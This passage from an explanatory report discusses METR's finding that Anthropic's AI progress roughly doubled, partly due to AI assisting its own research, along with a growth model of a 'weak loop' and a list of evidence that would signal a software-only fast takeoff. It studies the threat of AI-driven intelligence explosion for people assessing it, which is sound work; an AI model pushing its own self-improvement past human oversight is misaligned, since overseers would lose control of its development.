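METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and judged overall that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

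Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October 2026.

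METR looked for causes of the acceleration other than AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. It guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.7.

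Employees gave far higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, they said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. The interviews suggested that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

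METR lists reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers and may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But further automation could speed up research more than METR expects. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or compute would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the study.

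Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

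Anthropic's estimates had risen quickly. Earlier in 2026 it wrote that AI would double the company's overall pace of progress only if productivity gains were roughly ten times larger than those it observed, as quoted in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If the observed gain was fourfold, a fortyfold gain would double the pace of progress, and on the same curve a fourfold gain would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. Redwood Research doubted this and expected a fortyfold speed-up of people's work to more than double the pace. In September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated that progress had become at least 1.5 times as fast, according to thezvi. That figure is compatible with METR's interval.

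METR's finding also gives a rough check on the 9 per cent. Suppose software and training compute each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, and compute kept growing at the same pace. Software progress must then have tripled for total progress to double. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, it made software progress 2.1 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This takes 2.1 times the research effort if λ is one, or 4.6 times if λ is 0.5. Over 16 index points, that is a gain of about 5 per cent per point in the first case and 10 per cent in the second.

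Anthropic's newest internal models probably score well over 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower both figures. Ideas also became harder to find over the year, so the true rise in effort was probably somewhat larger. The result is in the same range as Cunningham and colleagues' 9 per cent and below the 15 per cent they require.

### How a weak loop can double the pace

The threshold assumes that human labour and compute stay fixed, but in 2026 companies were hiring staff and adding chips quickly. They could also redirect existing chips quickly, as OpenAI did when it increased the share of research compute used for internal coding 100-fold. A company that begins to use AI heavily gets a boost from capabilities it had already built, even if the next model adds little.

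A simple calculation shows how large the effect of a weak loop can be. Let *k* be the strength of the loop, *g* the growth rate of the people and compute that companies put into research, and *h* the growth rate of training compute. Training compute matters because it makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research effort. If *r* is one, software in the long run grows as fast as research effort:

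growth rate of *A* = *g* + *k* · (growth rate of *A* + *h*)

Solving for the growth rate of *A* gives

growth rate of *A* = (*g* + *k* · *h*) / (1 − *k*)

The table compares this with a world in which AI does no research. It assumes that the inputs to research triple each year.

| Strength of the loop | Software growth relative to no loop, training compute constant | Software growth relative to no loop, training compute growing 4.5x a year |
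|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times | 4.6 times |

In every row, the growth rate rises and then levels off because the loop is below the threshold. If training compute grows at its historical pace, a loop of strength 0.3 eventually doubles the growth rate of software. Tripling it, as Anthropic may have done, takes a strength of just under 0.5. Growth takes time to reach these long-run rates, so a faster pace after one year could reflect a somewhat stronger loop or a one-off boost from putting AI to work.

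METR's doubling is therefore roughly what Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.6 implies, and it neither shows nor rules out that the loop has passed the threshold. A loop slightly above the threshold would produce a similar doubling before growth sped up further, and METR compared only two periods. A better test would be whether the growth rate kept rising after compute growth had slowed.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

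Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could collect and share without revealing much about their methods. The largest gaps are in data on how fast companies' algorithms improve, how the companies divide their research spending, and how much of the research AI does. The table gives their main requests.

| What the data would help measure | What companies could publish |
|---|---|
| Returns to research, *r* | Training compute of models released since 2024; yearly research spending, with an index of what research inputs cost |
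| Growth and composition of research effort | Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers; compute used for experiments and for running AI researchers, by area and over time |
| Research effort gained from better AI, ε_R | Randomised trials of the productivity gain from a more capable model; results of AI systems working alone on real training problems |
| Capability gained from better algorithms, ε_C | Efficiency gains measured at several scales of training; compute used in post-training |
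| Strength of the money loop | Spending on data; revenue over time; how the cost of raising money changes as capabilities improve |

The economists cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. But no company has published what it spends on running AI systems for research. An easy first step would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

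*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists observations that would make an explosion driven by software alone more likely and grades many of them by strength. Accelerating progress is the most immediate sign that returns exceed one, but it does not separate the effect of more research labour from that of more experiments. The post therefore rates acceleration as strong evidence if it continues after the supply of chips has nearly stopped growing. A randomised trial showing that gains from research labour compound would also be strong evidence, as would a study that reliably separates the effect of labour from that of compute. It would be medium-strength evidence if companies kept making up for a shortage of compute with talent, as Anthropic did.

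The post ranks large productivity gains from AI programmers as only a weak signal, because after full automation, judgement about what to research is more likely to limit progress than the ability to write code. Most of the 2026 evidence, including the surveys and counts of code, is of this kind. METR's study goes further because it measured the company's progress directly and ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. But the published findings don't show how much of the speed-up came from additional experiments.

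Other observations in the post concern whether research needs much compute. Important discoveries by universities with only a few chips, or by Chinese companies short of chips because of export controls, would be strong evidence that it doesn't. Methods developed in small experiments that also work in large models would be equally strong evidence. Mathematical or conceptual advances would be weaker evidence, since AI systems might need a lot of computing time to find them.

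Evidence on whether the returns will last is harder to get, because current progress reveals little about ideas that nobody has yet tried to find. According to the post, lasting returns would be more likely if algorithmic progress stayed steady for several years without a matching rise in labour, and if major inventions such as the transformer kept arriving at regular intervals. Evidence from neuroscience that brains use much more efficient learning methods would also help, because it would show that there is more to discover. Some relevant evidence should arrive within a year, according to the post, and reasonably decisive evidence by 2030.

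One reader objected that an explosion might begin only when AI systems can increase something that human researchers have never been able to increase much, such as the ability to reach a good design from very few experiments. A weak loop measured during early automation would then not rule out an explosion at a higher level of capability. The post's author replied that early AI researchers will probably work much like a large human workforce, so low returns in that period would still make an explosion less likely.
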